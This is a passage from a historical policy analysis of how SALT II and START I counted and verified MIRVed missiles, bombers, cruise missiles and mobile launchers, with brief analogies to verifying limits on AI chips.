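The type rule establishes which missiles are MIRVed, but not how many warheads each one has. Article IV, paragraph 10, bars both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than the maximum it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. The agreed statements list these maximums for ICBMs and SLBMs. The treaty uses Soviet designations, so the missile Americans called the SS-18 appears as the RS-20.

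| Missile | Owner | Most reentry vehicles in a test |
|---|---|---:|
| Minuteman III (ICBM) | United States | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 (SLBM) | United States | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (SLBM) | United States | 7 |
| RS-16, or SS-17 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 4 |
| RS-18, or SS-19 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 6 |
| RS-20, or SS-18 (ICBM) | Soviet Union | 10 |
| RSM-50, or SS-N-18 (SLBM) | Soviet Union | 7 |

Each side could also develop one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten reentry vehicles. The number of reentry vehicles could not exceed the highest number tested on that type by the twenty-fifth launch, or by the last launch before deployment if that came first. The general ceiling for SLBMs, including new ones, was fourteen. To stop either side from making room for more warheads by shrinking them, the treaty also barred existing MIRVed ICBMs from carrying reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest already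 tested on that type.

Multiplying these maxima by the number of launchers would have given a poor count of each side's warheads. The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650 warheads, but using their tested maximum would have put the total at 3,850. The excess of 2,200 is slightly more than the 2,154 warheads on the entire American ICBM force, which also included 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titans. The error would have been much smaller for the SS-18, whose main MIRVed version did carry its maximum of ten.

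SALT II avoids this problem by having no total for warheads. Its maxima limit what each missile may carry, and the parties added a lower limit for Minuteman III. The United States stated that it would not test or deploy the missile with more than three reentry vehicles during the term of the treaty. The Soviets could watch the tests, but they mostly had to trust the Americans about the deployed missiles. START I later gave each type of missile an agreed number of warheads instead.

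Together, the launcher ceilings and the maxima still capped the number of warheads. With 308 SS-18s carrying ten warheads each and the other 512 permitted launchers filled with SS-19s carrying six, the Soviet Union could have had 6,152 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. Replacing the SS-19s with a new ten-warhead missile would have raised this to 8,200. These limits were very high, and the maxima did not reduce existing forces. But the maxima did stop the number of warheads per missile from rising, which mattered most for the SS-18, which supporters of the treaty argued was big enough to carry 20 or more.

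### Releases that released nothing

A state could get around a maximum based on tests. The hard part of adding a warhead to a MIRVed missile is getting the bus to aim and release it without disturbing it. In a test, the bus could release ten reentry vehicles and then perform the maneuvers for two more without releasing anything, so the engineers would learn how to deliver twelve.

The SS-18 tests of 1978 made this a practical issue. In a test that December, by most accounts, the bus released ten reentry vehicles and then manoeuvred as if to release at least two more. The Soviets might have been practising for a larger load or for the release of decoys, which a bus may drop in a similar way. A radar track of the bus alone could not show which.

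The treaty therefore counted manoeuvres. After 1 May 1979, the number of "procedures for releasing or for dispensing" in any test could not exceed the maximum for that type of missile, even if the missile released nothing. Releasing decoys and other penetration aids did not count, but only if the procedure differed from the one for reentry vehicles, so the burden was on the tester to make the two look different.

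Because of the cut-off date, the earlier SS-18 tests did not raise the missile's maximum, which stayed at ten warheads. Soviet engineers still had what they had learned from those tests, but a crew firing a missile with more than ten warheads would have had to rely on a loading that its designers had never been able to test in full and could not keep rehearsing. It is hard to say how much this would have worried the Soviet military. It probably restrained a planned first strike, where reliability matters a great deal, more than it restrained retaliation.

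### Telemetry and the stations in Iran

Several of these rules depended on weights, which analysts estimated largely from telemetry. The Soviet Union encrypted data from SS-18 tests during 1978, which made telemetry a somewhat urgent issue in the last months of the talks.

The compromise let each side choose how to transmit its telemetry, including in code, but barred it from deliberately denying telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty." The text doesn't list the measurements that had to stay readable or specify who decides whether a given use of encryption impedes verification.

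Such a list would have been hard to write. A missile sends back many measurements, and some have nothing to do with any treaty limit. To complain about a missing measurement, the Americans would have had to explain why they needed it, which would have revealed how their analysts worked and perhaps what their receivers could pick up. When the Soviets later asked which data the United States needed, the Americans declined to say. The Soviets could then reply, reasonably but also conveniently, that they did not know what they were supposed to leave uncoded.

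The treaty was clearer about a different kind of concealment, and specifically banned attempts to hide which missile had come from which launcher during a test. This was part of extending the ban on deliberate concealment to testing, which the Soviets had argued lay outside SALT I. The second step of the type rule depended on matching missiles to launchers, because analysts had to see a MIRVed missile and its launcher together.

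Meanwhile, the United States lost some of its best listening posts when the Iranian revolution closed its stations in northern Iran in early 1979, a few months before the signing. The stations had picked up signals from missiles soon after they left the Soviet test site at Tyuratam, while the curve of the Earth still hid them from most other receivers. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said the United States would need about a year to recover enough capability to verify SALT II. Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, reportedly told senators that replacing everything would take until 1984.

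Opponents took this as evidence that officials disagreed about whether they could verify the treaty, but Brown's estimate was for the capability that the treaty required, while Turner's was for all the intelligence that the stations had provided. A one-year delay was acceptable for some limits, such as those on silos, which did not depend on the stations in Iran. It was a more serious problem for the limits on new missiles, because an analyst who misses a missile's first flights may not get another chance to observe them.

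### The case against the treaty

In 1978 the Heritage Foundation noted that some observers thought verifiability might be the most important standard for judging the new agreement. But many of the treaty's critics would have opposed it even with perfect verification, because they objected mainly to the forces it allowed.

General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, was one of them. In *Edward L. Rowny*, he recalled that the Soviets had put between four and ten warheads on each of their new ICBMs, compared with one or three on the Minutemen. He gave the Soviet advantage as 3 to 1 in ICBM warheads and 3½ to 1 in throw-weight. In his view, the extra throw-weight also allowed better guidance equipment, which improved accuracy. The United States could once ignore the difference in numbers because its missiles were more accurate, but the Soviets had caught up.

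The critics feared a first strike against American silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes a typical estimate from the period that the Soviets could soon, in theory, destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of their 1,400. If the 210 were SS-18s with ten warheads each, they would deliver 2,100 warheads, or about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. After such a strike, the United States would have lost its only weapons capable of attacking Soviet silos, while the Soviets would still have had most of their missiles.

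SALT II did not prevent this attack. It allowed the Soviet Union 308 heavy missiles, and under these assumptions the limit would have had to be well below 210 to rule the attack out. Critics therefore argued that equal ceilings on launchers obscured an inequality in what the launchers could do. Nitze later warned of the same fault in counting rules.

There are two main replies, and they don't depend on each other. One is that silos were only part of the American force. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, the submarines and bombers could each destroy "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value", and the surviving ICBMs could do much of the same damage. A Soviet leader planning a first strike would have had to expect this retaliation. The critics did not really dispute the number, but they doubted that a president who had lost his ICBMs would order attacks on cities,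 knowing that the Soviets would then attack American cities.

The other reply is that the treaty has to be compared with having no treaty. Rowny's ratios describe missiles the Soviets had already tested, and nothing suggests the Soviets would have given them up if the Senate rejected SALT II. Without the maximum of ten, an SS-18 might have carried 20 warheads, and 105 missiles could have delivered the same 2,100. The treaty did little to help American silos survive, but it limited how much worse the threat to them could get. This argument seems to deserve more weight than it usually received in 1979, although it was never likely to satisfy people who wanted the heavy missiles gone.

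American choices also caused part of the imbalance. The United States was free to put more than three warheads on each Minuteman III until it promised not to, though the warheads would have been smaller and the missile's range probably shorter. It put most of its warheads at sea instead. Counting submarines and bombers, it was still well ahead in strategic warheads in 1980.

### A treaty in practice only

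The Senate never voted on SALT II. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six in November 1979, which suggested that the two-thirds majority it needed in the full Senate would be hard to win. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate.

Both governments nevertheless said they would act consistently with the treaty if the other did. Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" during his campaign for president, but in May 1982 he too said that the United States would not undercut it while the Soviets showed equal restraint. This political commitment did not cover the cut to 2,250, which would have become an obligation only once the treaty entered into force, so the Soviet Union never made it.

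The inner ceilings had more effect. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s, or 818 MIRVed ICBM launchers in total. That this was just two below the limit of 820 is unlikely to be a coincidence. With the maximum number of warheads tested on each type, those missiles could carry 5,840. Adding the warheads on about 580 single-warhead ICBMs gives almost exactly Rowny's ratio of 3 to 1 over the 2,154 on American ICBMs. The launcher limit was working, but the number of warheads had still grown enormously.

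The United States also gave up weapons to stay within the ceilings. When a new Ohio-class submarine was about to go to sea in 1985, Reagan decided to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine to keep the total for MIRVed missiles within 1,200.

### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

The most serious dispute over the treaty's terms was about when a missile counted as a new type. Article IV allowed each side only one new type of ICBM but let it modernize existing ones. The treaty therefore defined an ICBM as new if it differed from earlier ones in the number of its stages, in the propellant of any stage, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

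The rule had exceptions for harmless changes. For example, an owner could fly an existing missile with fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids, even if this cut its throw-weight by more than 5 per cent. The owner could also adjust the design of the one permitted new type during early tests, but had to stay within 5 per cent of the values reached by the twenty-fifth launch or the last one before deployment, whichever came first.

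The Soviet Union declared the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing another missile, the single-warhead SS-25, which it described as a modernized version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The SS-25 and SS-13 both used solid fuel and had three stages. The Americans concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight was far more than 5 per cent above the SS-13's. The Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight.

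A 5 per cent threshold was very narrow given that American estimates of missile volume could be off by 10 per cent and the data on the SS-13 came from old tests. The parties had not exchanged figures for the SS-13's throw-weight, so the rule measured change from a baseline they had never agreed on. Encryption also hid measurements that would have helped analysts estimate the new missile.

The Reagan administration's second argument, which did not depend on the SS-13, was that the SS-25 broke the treaty whether it was an existing type or a new one. If it was an existing type, as the Soviets claimed, its single reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight. American estimates, on which this part of the argument relied, put it below half. If the missile was a new type, the half-weight rule did not apply, but the Soviets had already used their one permitted new type on the SS-24.

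In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the SS-25 was a probable violation, and a year later he dropped the word "probable". He also reported telemetry encryption as a violation. His reports also covered the SS-16, which the treaty banned by name.

Data released later support the American position on throw-weight. In the figures exchanged for START I in 1991, the Soviet Union gave the SS-13 a throw-weight of 600 kilograms and the SS-25 one of 1,000. That is an increase of 67 per cent, whereas a 5 per cent increase would have been 30 kilograms. START I defined throw-weight somewhat differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change in definition probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

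Many American strategists preferred single-warhead missiles like the SS-25 because they were less attractive targets and less suited to a first strike. But the administration's concern about the violation was whether the Soviets could ignore a limit when it became inconvenient. Defenders of the treaty answered that the Soviets were still dismantling older missiles and submarines to stay within the numerical ceilings, and that the United States would lose those ceilings if it abandoned the treaty.

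SALT II would have expired by its own terms on 31 December 1985. Citing Soviet violations, Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would base decisions about its forces on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. The United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 that November, when the Air Force put its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles into service.

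## Bombers: visible differences that prove a missing capability

The type rule suits missiles because a missile does only one thing, whereas the same airplane can do several. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union flew its Tu-95 as a bomber, a trainer and a naval reconnaissance aircraft, and used the nearly identical Tu-142 to hunt submarines. It had also turned some Myasishchev bombers into tankers that refuelled other aircraft in flight. The American B-52 carried bombs, but the Air Force planned to equip part of the fleet with long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead to the target.

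A strict type rule would have counted all versions of an airplane alike and hurt the United States most. According to figures the two governments exchanged in June 1979, the United States had 573 heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-52s, and only three were equipped for long-range cruise missiles. If the rule had counted every B-52 as a cruise-missile carrier because of those three, the American total under the second ceiling would have risen from 1,049 to about 1,600, far above the limit of 1,320. The rule would also have counted Soviet tankers as bombers.

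### What the treaty asked of an airplane

SALT II names the B-52, the B-1, the Tu-95 and the Myasishchev as heavy bombers. It also covers any future type that can do the same job at least as well, and any bomber type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. An airplane of a heavy bomber type counts unless it has what the treaty calls functionally related observable differences, or FRODs. A common understanding signed with the treaty defines these as "differences in the observable features of airplanes which indicate whether or not" they can perform a particular mission, such as that of a heavy bomber or a cruise-missile carrier. The differences must be verifiable by national technical means, with some cooperation from the owner if necessary.

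To be "functionally related", a FROD has to cause the incapacity, and the other side also has to be able to see it. A missing bomb bay would qualify, but a painted stripe would not, however easy it was to see, because a bomber with a stripe can still drop bombs. The definition leaves out how long the owner would need to reverse the change, which matters about as much. An airplane that a ground crew could refit in a weekend might still meet the wording, and the same doubt would apply to an AI chip with a function switched off.

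The treaty also has a weaker standard, the "externally observable difference", which requires two versions of an airplane to look different but not to differ in what they can do.

| Airplane | What its owner wanted | What the treaty required |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomber type used as a tanker or in another support role | To keep it out of every ceiling | A FROD |
| B-52, B-1, Tu-95 or Myasishchev bomber without long-range cruise missiles | To keep it out of the 1,320 ceiling only | An externally observable difference |
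| Another bomber whose type is equipped for long-range cruise missiles, but which cannot carry them itself | To keep it out of both the main ceiling and the 1,320 | A FROD |
| Up to 16 airplanes for testing long-range cruise missiles | To keep them out of the main ceiling | In general, a FROD setting them apart from ordinary airplanes of the type |
| Tu-142 in its anti-submarine configuration | To keep it out of every ceiling | Nothing further, because the treaty exempts it by name |

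The weaker standard was probably acceptable because a mistake would have had smaller consequences. A B-52 without cruise missiles still counted under the main ceiling, so an analyst who misidentified it would only have put it under the wrong sublimit, whereas one who mistook a bomber for a tanker would have left it out of the count. It would also have been hard to make a B-52 visibly incapable of carrying cruise missiles without ruining it as a bomber.

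A B-52 that had never been equipped for cruise missiles only had to look different from one that had. To take a former cruise-missile carrier out of the count, the treaty required functionally related observable differences (FRODs) showing that the bomber could no longer carry them. A bomber newly converted to carry cruise missiles began to count when it left the conversion shop, which was also when a satellite could first see it.

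### Tankers and submarine hunters

The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers when Brezhnev signed the treaty, besides the 156 heavy bombers in the data exchange. It promised to add FRODs to all 31 within six months of the treaty's entry into force, to show that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. If the tankers had counted toward the ceiling, the Soviets would have had to scrap another 31 weapons to reach it.

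The treaty doesn't specify the alteration. Permanently closing the bomb bay would have been an obvious choice, since a bomber needs the bay to carry its bombs, but the bay is on the underside of the airplane, where a satellite has the worst view. This may be one reason the definition allows for cooperative measures. The idea was never properly tested, because the treaty did not enter into force and the six months never began.

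START I later dealt with these airplanes without requiring visible proof that they could not work as bombers. Its *Agreed Statements* put every remaining airplane of the type into a separate class of "former heavy bombers", except for three that the Soviets had converted to carry oversized cargo. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, an American government commentary, the cargo was for the Soviet space shuttle. Those three needed their own exemption because the definition of a former heavy bomber covered only tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jammers.

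The Tu-142 was different because the Soviets did not have to alter it. SALT II declares that the airplane, in its anti-submarine configuration, is a different type from the heavy bombers. The Soviets could go on improving it for that role, and both sides agreed that the exemption set no precedent. The American commentary on START describes the Tu-142's design as "essentially identical" to that of the Tu-95. Analysts could see anti-submarine equipment, and presumably where the airplanes were based and how crews used them, but none of this proved that the airframe could not carry bombs.

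That was a fair description of a fleet with a settled role, and the phrase "current configuration" left room to object if the role changed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a new cruise-missile bomber, the Tu-95MS, from the Tu-142 design. It counted as a heavy bomber, so the exemption didn't hide it, but it shows that the airframe alone could prove little about an aircraft's mission.

### Six hundred kilometres

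Under SALT II, a bomber counted toward the 1,320 ceiling if it was equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, but not if it was equipped only for shorter-range ones. The treaty also classified cruise missiles by type, so if one missile could fly farther than 600 kilometres, all missiles of that type counted as long-range. A single test flight beyond that distance was sufficient proof.

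It was hard to establish that a missile could not fly that far. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) gives the dimensions of the American Tomahawk as just over 20 feet long and 21 inches across, set by the torpedo tubes it had to fit. It had flown more than 2,000 miles in tests. An anti-ship version with the same outside dimensions had a range of about 450 kilometres, because it carried a heavier conventional warhead and used a different engine. The two versions fell on opposite sides of the threshold because of differences that were all inside the missile.

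Flight tests were less useful for verifying the range of cruise missiles than of ballistic missiles. The missile was hard to track because it flew below 200 feet and had a radar cross-section about a thousandth of a B-52's, which Huisken compares with a seagull's. A test could prove that a missile was long-range if it flew far enough, but a shorter flight could hardly rule this out. At its cruising speed of 530 miles per hour, the missile would take about 42 minutes to cover 600 kilometres. An engineer could end the flight after 40 minutes with plenty of fuel left, and a distant observer would have had trouble telling that the missile had not run out.

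The negotiators at least defined range carefully, measuring it along the missile's path over the ground until its fuel ran out. A missile that weaved around hills to reach a target 500 kilometres away could therefore still count as long-range. They also let the owner treat a shorter-range missile as a separate type if it looked different from the long-range ones. As with the B-52, the visible difference did not have to be what shortened the range.

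The treaty then limited how many long-range cruise missiles the bombers could carry. A side could deploy no more than an average of 28 per cruise-missile bomber, and no B-52, B-1, Tu-95 or Myasishchev could be equipped for more than 20. A fleet made up only of those bombers could therefore never reach the average. The number 28 mattered only for a new, larger carrier. Suppose a country had 100 bombers with 20 missiles each and wanted to add *n* new airplanes carrying 60 each. The rule would require

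$$100 \times 20 + 60n \leq 28(100 + n)$$

which gives *n* ≤ 25. The unused allowance on the older bombers would make room for 25 of the large ones.

Here too, the treaty counted each bomber as carrying the most missiles for which any bomber of its type was equipped, regardless of its actual load. Analysts therefore didn't have to count missiles under wings, which would have been of little use because a crew can change a bomber's load between flights.

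### The wing root of the B-52

The United States followed the weaker standard when it put cruise missiles on its B-52s, even though the Senate had never approved the treaty. AirVectors, an aviation history site, reports that from 1982 the Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs to carry 12 missiles each under their wings. It also added "strakelets", small extensions where the front edge of the wing meets the fuselage, to mark these planes as cruise-missile carriers. Satellites had to be able to see the mark, and the strakelets suited this because they changed the airplane's outline from above.

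The strakelet had nothing to do with carrying missiles. The missiles hung from pylons farther out, and a B-52 without strakelets could in principle have carried the same pylons. Strakelets were also put on the bombers equipped to carry missiles, not on those that weren't. This helped the Soviets count the carriers that the Americans wanted to declare, but a government intending to cheat would have converted more bombers and left the strakelets off. To detect that, analysts could look for the conversion work, the pylons and the missiles.

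The mark was very useful for ordinary accounting because the plan kept changing. *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that in October 1981 the Air Force cut the number of B-52Gs it meant to convert from 172 to 105. Because each converted bomber was marked, the Soviets could track the reduction. The Air Force later converted its whole fleet of newer B-52Hs, so there was no need to tell one H from another. Each B-52H could carry 20 missiles, 12 under the wings and eight in the bomb bay, which was exactly the treaty's maximum.

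### The Backfire

The dispute over the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which Americans called the Backfire, was about how far it could fly. According to Colonel Stephen Croker's *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the preliminary American analysis put its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles (roughly 8,800 to 9,600 kilometres). The published figure for its combat radius, the distance at which it could attack and still get home, was more than 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres).

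These figures are consistent, since a radius is about half a range, but they support different conclusions. The Backfire could reach the United States on a one-way flight, but probably not if it had to return. It also had a probe for refuelling in the air. The Heritage Foundation called the common definition of a heavy bomber, an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 kilometres, somewhat deceptive because range also depends on factors such as payload. No visible feature of the airplane could have settled the question.

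American officials could not agree on whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber either. Croker recounts that Kissinger told the delegation in 1973 to drop the Backfire issue, and said after Vladivostok that the airplane was not a heavy bomber. Senator Jackson objected, and Kissinger then allowed the delegation to raise it. Defense Secretary Schlesinger told the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, that he expected nothing to come of this, "but try it anyway." Intelligence estimates generally gave the airplane some marginal intercontinental capability, but the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency soon disagreed, which convinced Johnson that his case was weak.

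Washington had weakened the case further by giving the delegation figures only for flights without refuelling. It did not want to discuss refuelling because its own bombers depended heavily on tankers, which it wanted to keep out of the talks. Johnson concluded that the Soviets would never agree to count the Backfire under the ceiling, because they would have had to give up other weapons to make room for it.

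The two sides dealt with the Backfire outside the treaty. In Vienna on 16 June 1979, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the airplane the ability to strike the United States, whether by increasing its radius or by refuelling it in flight. The Soviet Union also promised not to raise the production rate, and Brezhnev confirmed that this meant no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

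The production promise was more useful because analysts could compare it with the number of new airplanes, though it still allowed nearly 200 more Backfires by the end of 1985. The range promise was weaker. Croker reports that the Defense Department thought the Soviets could upgrade the airplane fairly quickly with extra fuel tanks, or more slowly with better engines or a longer fuselage. Observers could have seen a longer fuselage but not a tank in the bomb bay. By most accounts, the Soviets later removed the refuelling probes. This was at least a real limit that observers could see, although refitting a probe would presumably be a small job.

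The Backfire might also have entered the count because of cruise missiles. Huisken reports that American officials revealed in February 1979 that it had been test-launching a cruise missile that flew about 750 miles, twice the treaty's threshold. Equipping the type for such missiles would have made it a heavy bomber. The treaty makes an exception for airplanes other than heavy bombers that had tested long-range cruise missiles before 7 March 1979. They may continue the tests for six months after entry into force, and after that only if they have FRODs. The date suggests that the negotiators wrote this exception for the Backfire.

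Opponents of SALT II emphasized the omission. Croker, writing soon after the signing, did not think the Backfire was a major issue in the talks, but he correctly expected the exemption to be very hard to reverse. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* records another separate declaration on the Backfire in July 1991, when the two sides signed START I. The Soviets promised to have no more than 300 Backfires in the air force and 200 in the navy, and again promised not to give them intercontinental range.

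### "Not equipped" under START I

START I replaced SALT II's two standards with one, "distinguishable". According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, another part of the American commentary, two kinds of bomber are distinguishable only if they differ in function. If the functional difference is inside the airplane, the owner must add an external one. The owner doesn't have to make either difference visible to satellites, because START I let the other side send inspectors when satellite pictures were inconclusive.

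The treaty sorted heavy bombers into five categories: those equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those equipped for other nuclear weapons, those equipped only for non-nuclear weapons, test aircraft and training aircraft. A bomber's category helped determine how many warheads the treaty assigned to it. Former heavy bombers were outside these categories but shared a limit of 75 with the non-nuclear and training bombers. A bomber converted into a tanker therefore remained subject to the treaty, whereas under SALT II the conversion would have removed it entirely.

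The Soviets wanted "not equipped" to mean that a bomber could not be equipped for the weapon in question. The Americans refused, and the final agreement rejected this reading. In the American account, the phrase "implies nothing about a hypothetical 'capability'" to carry the weapon later. The agreed standard was weaker than the one SALT II had set for the Myasishchev tankers, which needed visible differences showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet position was closer to the old idea of a FROD, but it would have been hard to satisfy because almost any large bomber can carry almost any weapon if its owner has enough time to rebuild it.

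Each side could choose the features that distinguished its own bombers. The Soviets complained in the last weeks of the talks that the American choices would be inadequate. American negotiators answered on 21 July 1991 that each side had a responsibility to choose "meaningful" features, and a dissatisfied side could take the matter to a joint commission. This arrangement relied heavily on good faith, although inspectors could check whether the chosen features were there.

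Inspection also made conversion easier to verify. Under SALT II, analysts had to notice an altered bomber after it left the workshop. Under START I, a country converted a bomber from one category to another at a declared facility, by changing parts such as the weapons bays and pylon attachment points, and the other side could send inspectors to confirm the result. START II, which was signed in 1993 but never entered into force, would have gone further by requiring each side to show the weapons its bombers were actually equipped to carry. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-10* explains that Russian inspectors would have seen the weapons areas of the stealthy B-2, which START I did not allow, though the Americans could have covered other parts of the airplane.

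The naval reconnaissance version of the Tu-95 was treated most thoroughly. In the *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991), the Soviets stated that these 37 airplanes had no bomb bays, no external beams for bombs or missiles, and no equipment for controlling such weapons. They also had extra radar domes under the fuselage and on the sides. The domes only helped observers recognize the airplane, which could not bomb anything because it lacked a bomb bay and beams. The Soviets agreed to exhibit one airplane and, on request, the other 36, and to keep all of them away from heavy bomber bases. In return, the 37 did not count even as former heavy bombers.

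### Twelve days to convert a B-1

The American B-1 raised the question of reversal most directly. The Air Force had tested two B-1s with long-range nuclear cruise missiles but had never deployed the bomber with them, so it wanted the whole deployed force in the category for other nuclear weapons. Under a strict type rule, those two tested airplanes would have put every B-1 in the cruise-missile category, just as a single MIRV test caused every missile of that type to be counted as MIRVed.

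The Americans relied on two physical features that prevented a B-1 from carrying the missile unless it was altered. They kept a movable bulkhead in a position that left the bomb bay too short for the missile. They also promised to cover all but two of the external joints for missile pylons, using "a process equivalent to welding". Mechanics needed the other two joints to jack up the airplane. The covers were visible from outside but the bulkhead was not, so the agreement opened every deployed B-1 to inspection during the period for checking the initial data. The Americans also agreed to exhibit a test B-1 that carried the missiles, so the Soviets could see what the capable version looked like.

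The number of joints caused a smaller problem. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation* explains that a B-1 had room for 22 missiles, 14 outside and eight inside, but START I allowed an American bomber no more than 20. The Air Force had no pylons for two sets of the joints and no plans to build any. The parties agreed not to count those two sets as long as their covers stayed on, even if the Air Force later converted the airplane.

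To slow any conversion, the agreement also barred the Air Force from storing the necessary equipment at ordinary B-1 bases: the pylons, the gear for loading them, the rotary launchers for the missiles and the special tools for moving the bulkhead. General-purpose equipment such as forklifts was exempt because the bases needed it to operate. In practice, a B-1 would have had to go to a major repair depot to be converted.

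In February 1991 an American official told the Soviets that converting a B-1 would take 11.5 to 13.5 days, an estimate offered for information and not as a commitment. That was much quicker than the six months Colby had once allowed for turning a Soviet control silo into a launcher. But converting the planned force of 100 bombers would take about 1,250 airplane-days. Even if depots handled ten at a time, that meant four months of bombers arriving and leaving. Enough secret conversions to matter would have been very hard to hide, though a few might have escaped notice.

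## Mobile missiles and reloads: when a launcher no longer means one missile

A limit on launchers limits missiles only if each launcher holds one missile and cannot quickly fire a second. Under Article IV of SALT II (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), neither side could store ICBMs at launch sites beyond "normal deployment requirements", which an agreed statement defined as one missile at each launcher. Neither side could supply the surrounding deployment areas with more missiles than it needed for deployment, maintenance, training and replacement, or develop, test or deploy "systems for rapid reload".

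These rules controlled where spare missiles could be, but not how many there were. That seemed safe as long as a missile was of little use without a silo. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 study for Congress, *MX Missile Basing*, noted that firing ICBMs without silos would first require considerable testing, which the other side could detect.

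### Forty silos in five days

Cold launch weakened the assumption that one launcher meant one missile, because a missile that ignites only after leaving its silo damages the silo much less. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 both used this method. In December 1978 a panel of the House Armed Services Committee, citing testimony it had heard, warned that crews could reload such silos within hours.

Two years later Robin Beard, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, said that the Soviets had practised doing so. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980), he described a five-day exercise in which crews reloaded 25 to 40 SS-18 silos. They moved real equipment but did not carry out a mass launch. If the whole SS-18 force could fire twice, its 308 silos could launch 6,160 warheads instead of 3,080 without changing any of the numbers that SALT II limited.

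Beard's figures don't settle whether the exercise broke the treaty. SALT II banned systems for rapid reload but never defined "rapid", although the informal American view was that it meant anything under 24 hours. Reloading 40 silos in five days could mean that one team spent three hours on each, or that 40 teams worked at the same time and each took up to five days. The crews may also have used ordinary loading equipment rather than a system designed for rapid reload. The clause on spare missiles might have been a better basis for a complaint, but only if the crews brought in extra missiles, and they could have practised by taking the same ones out and putting them back.

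The magazine conceded that it was unclear whether the exercise violated the treaty "in a narrow legal sense", but reported that most American analysts thought it went against the treaty's intent. Beard had released the information a month before a presidential election, in reply to the Secretary of State's claim that the vote was a referendum on arms control. The treaty was also not in force. Still, his broader complaint was fair. The magazine put the number of spare Soviet ICBMs in the thousands, and Senator Jake Garn said, "We have no idea how many missiles the Soviets have."

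Reloading mattered mainly in a long war, because the Americans could attack the silos after the first launch. But the magazine pointed out that they could not do this quickly and reliably until the new MX missile entered service, which it expected to happen in 1986.

### The SS-16 and its missing third stage

Silos stay in one place, but mobile launchers may have moved by the time anyone looks again. AI chips pose the same problem, because an owner can move them between data centres.

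The Soviet SS-20 was a mobile missile with a range of roughly 5,000 kilometres. SALT II covered land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, so it did not limit the SS-20. But the SS-20 used the first two stages of the SS-16, a three-stage ICBM also designed for mobile launchers. With a third stage and a different front end, an SS-20 would have been close to an SS-16. A Soviet crew might also have put an SS-16 on what looked like an SS-20 launcher.

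The United States had worried about the SS-16 since 1972. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* describes the American statement that mobile ICBMs would be inconsistent with the Interim Agreement as a warning that deploying the SS-16 in mobile form would be grounds for ending the agreement. The United States did not mean to rule out a mobile missile of its own.

SALT II's type rule could have dealt with the problem. If the Soviets had put one SS-16 on an SS-20 launcher, the rule would have counted the whole SS-20 force, more than 400 launchers by the mid-1980s, under a ceiling they already exceeded.

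The negotiators banned the SS-16 instead. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, and not to produce its third stage, reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. The clause doesn't mention the SS-20, but the list of parts makes sense only if the first two stages were going to stay in production for something else.

This meant that analysts did not have to treat an SS-20 launcher as a possible SS-16 launcher, but the Soviet Union had to give up a missile it had already developed. The production ban was hard to check because satellites could not see what a factory was assembling. Analysts could watch for flight tests, though, and without them a missile becomes less reliable over time. The clause also did not require the Soviets to destroy the SS-16s they already had, and in 1980 the magazine listed continued stockpiling among their questionable activities. The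 Reagan administration later reported a probable deployment at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. According to later Russian accounts, some SS-16s had been on duty there.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

The American plan for the MX missile posed a much harder counting problem. To protect the missiles from a first strike, the Carter administration wanted to hide 200 of them among 4,600 concrete shelters in Utah and Nevada. Each missile would have had its own cluster of 23 shelters, about a mile apart, and large trucks would have moved the missile and decoys among them. An attacker would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to destroy all 200 missiles without knowing where they were, but as few as 200 if it knew.

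The Soviets therefore had to know how many missiles there were without learning where they were. The Office of Technology Assessment described keeping the locations secret as one of the hardest parts of the plan. Decoys had to match the missile in weight, centre of gravity, magnetic field and many other properties that sensors might detect from outside, and crews had to handle both in the same way.

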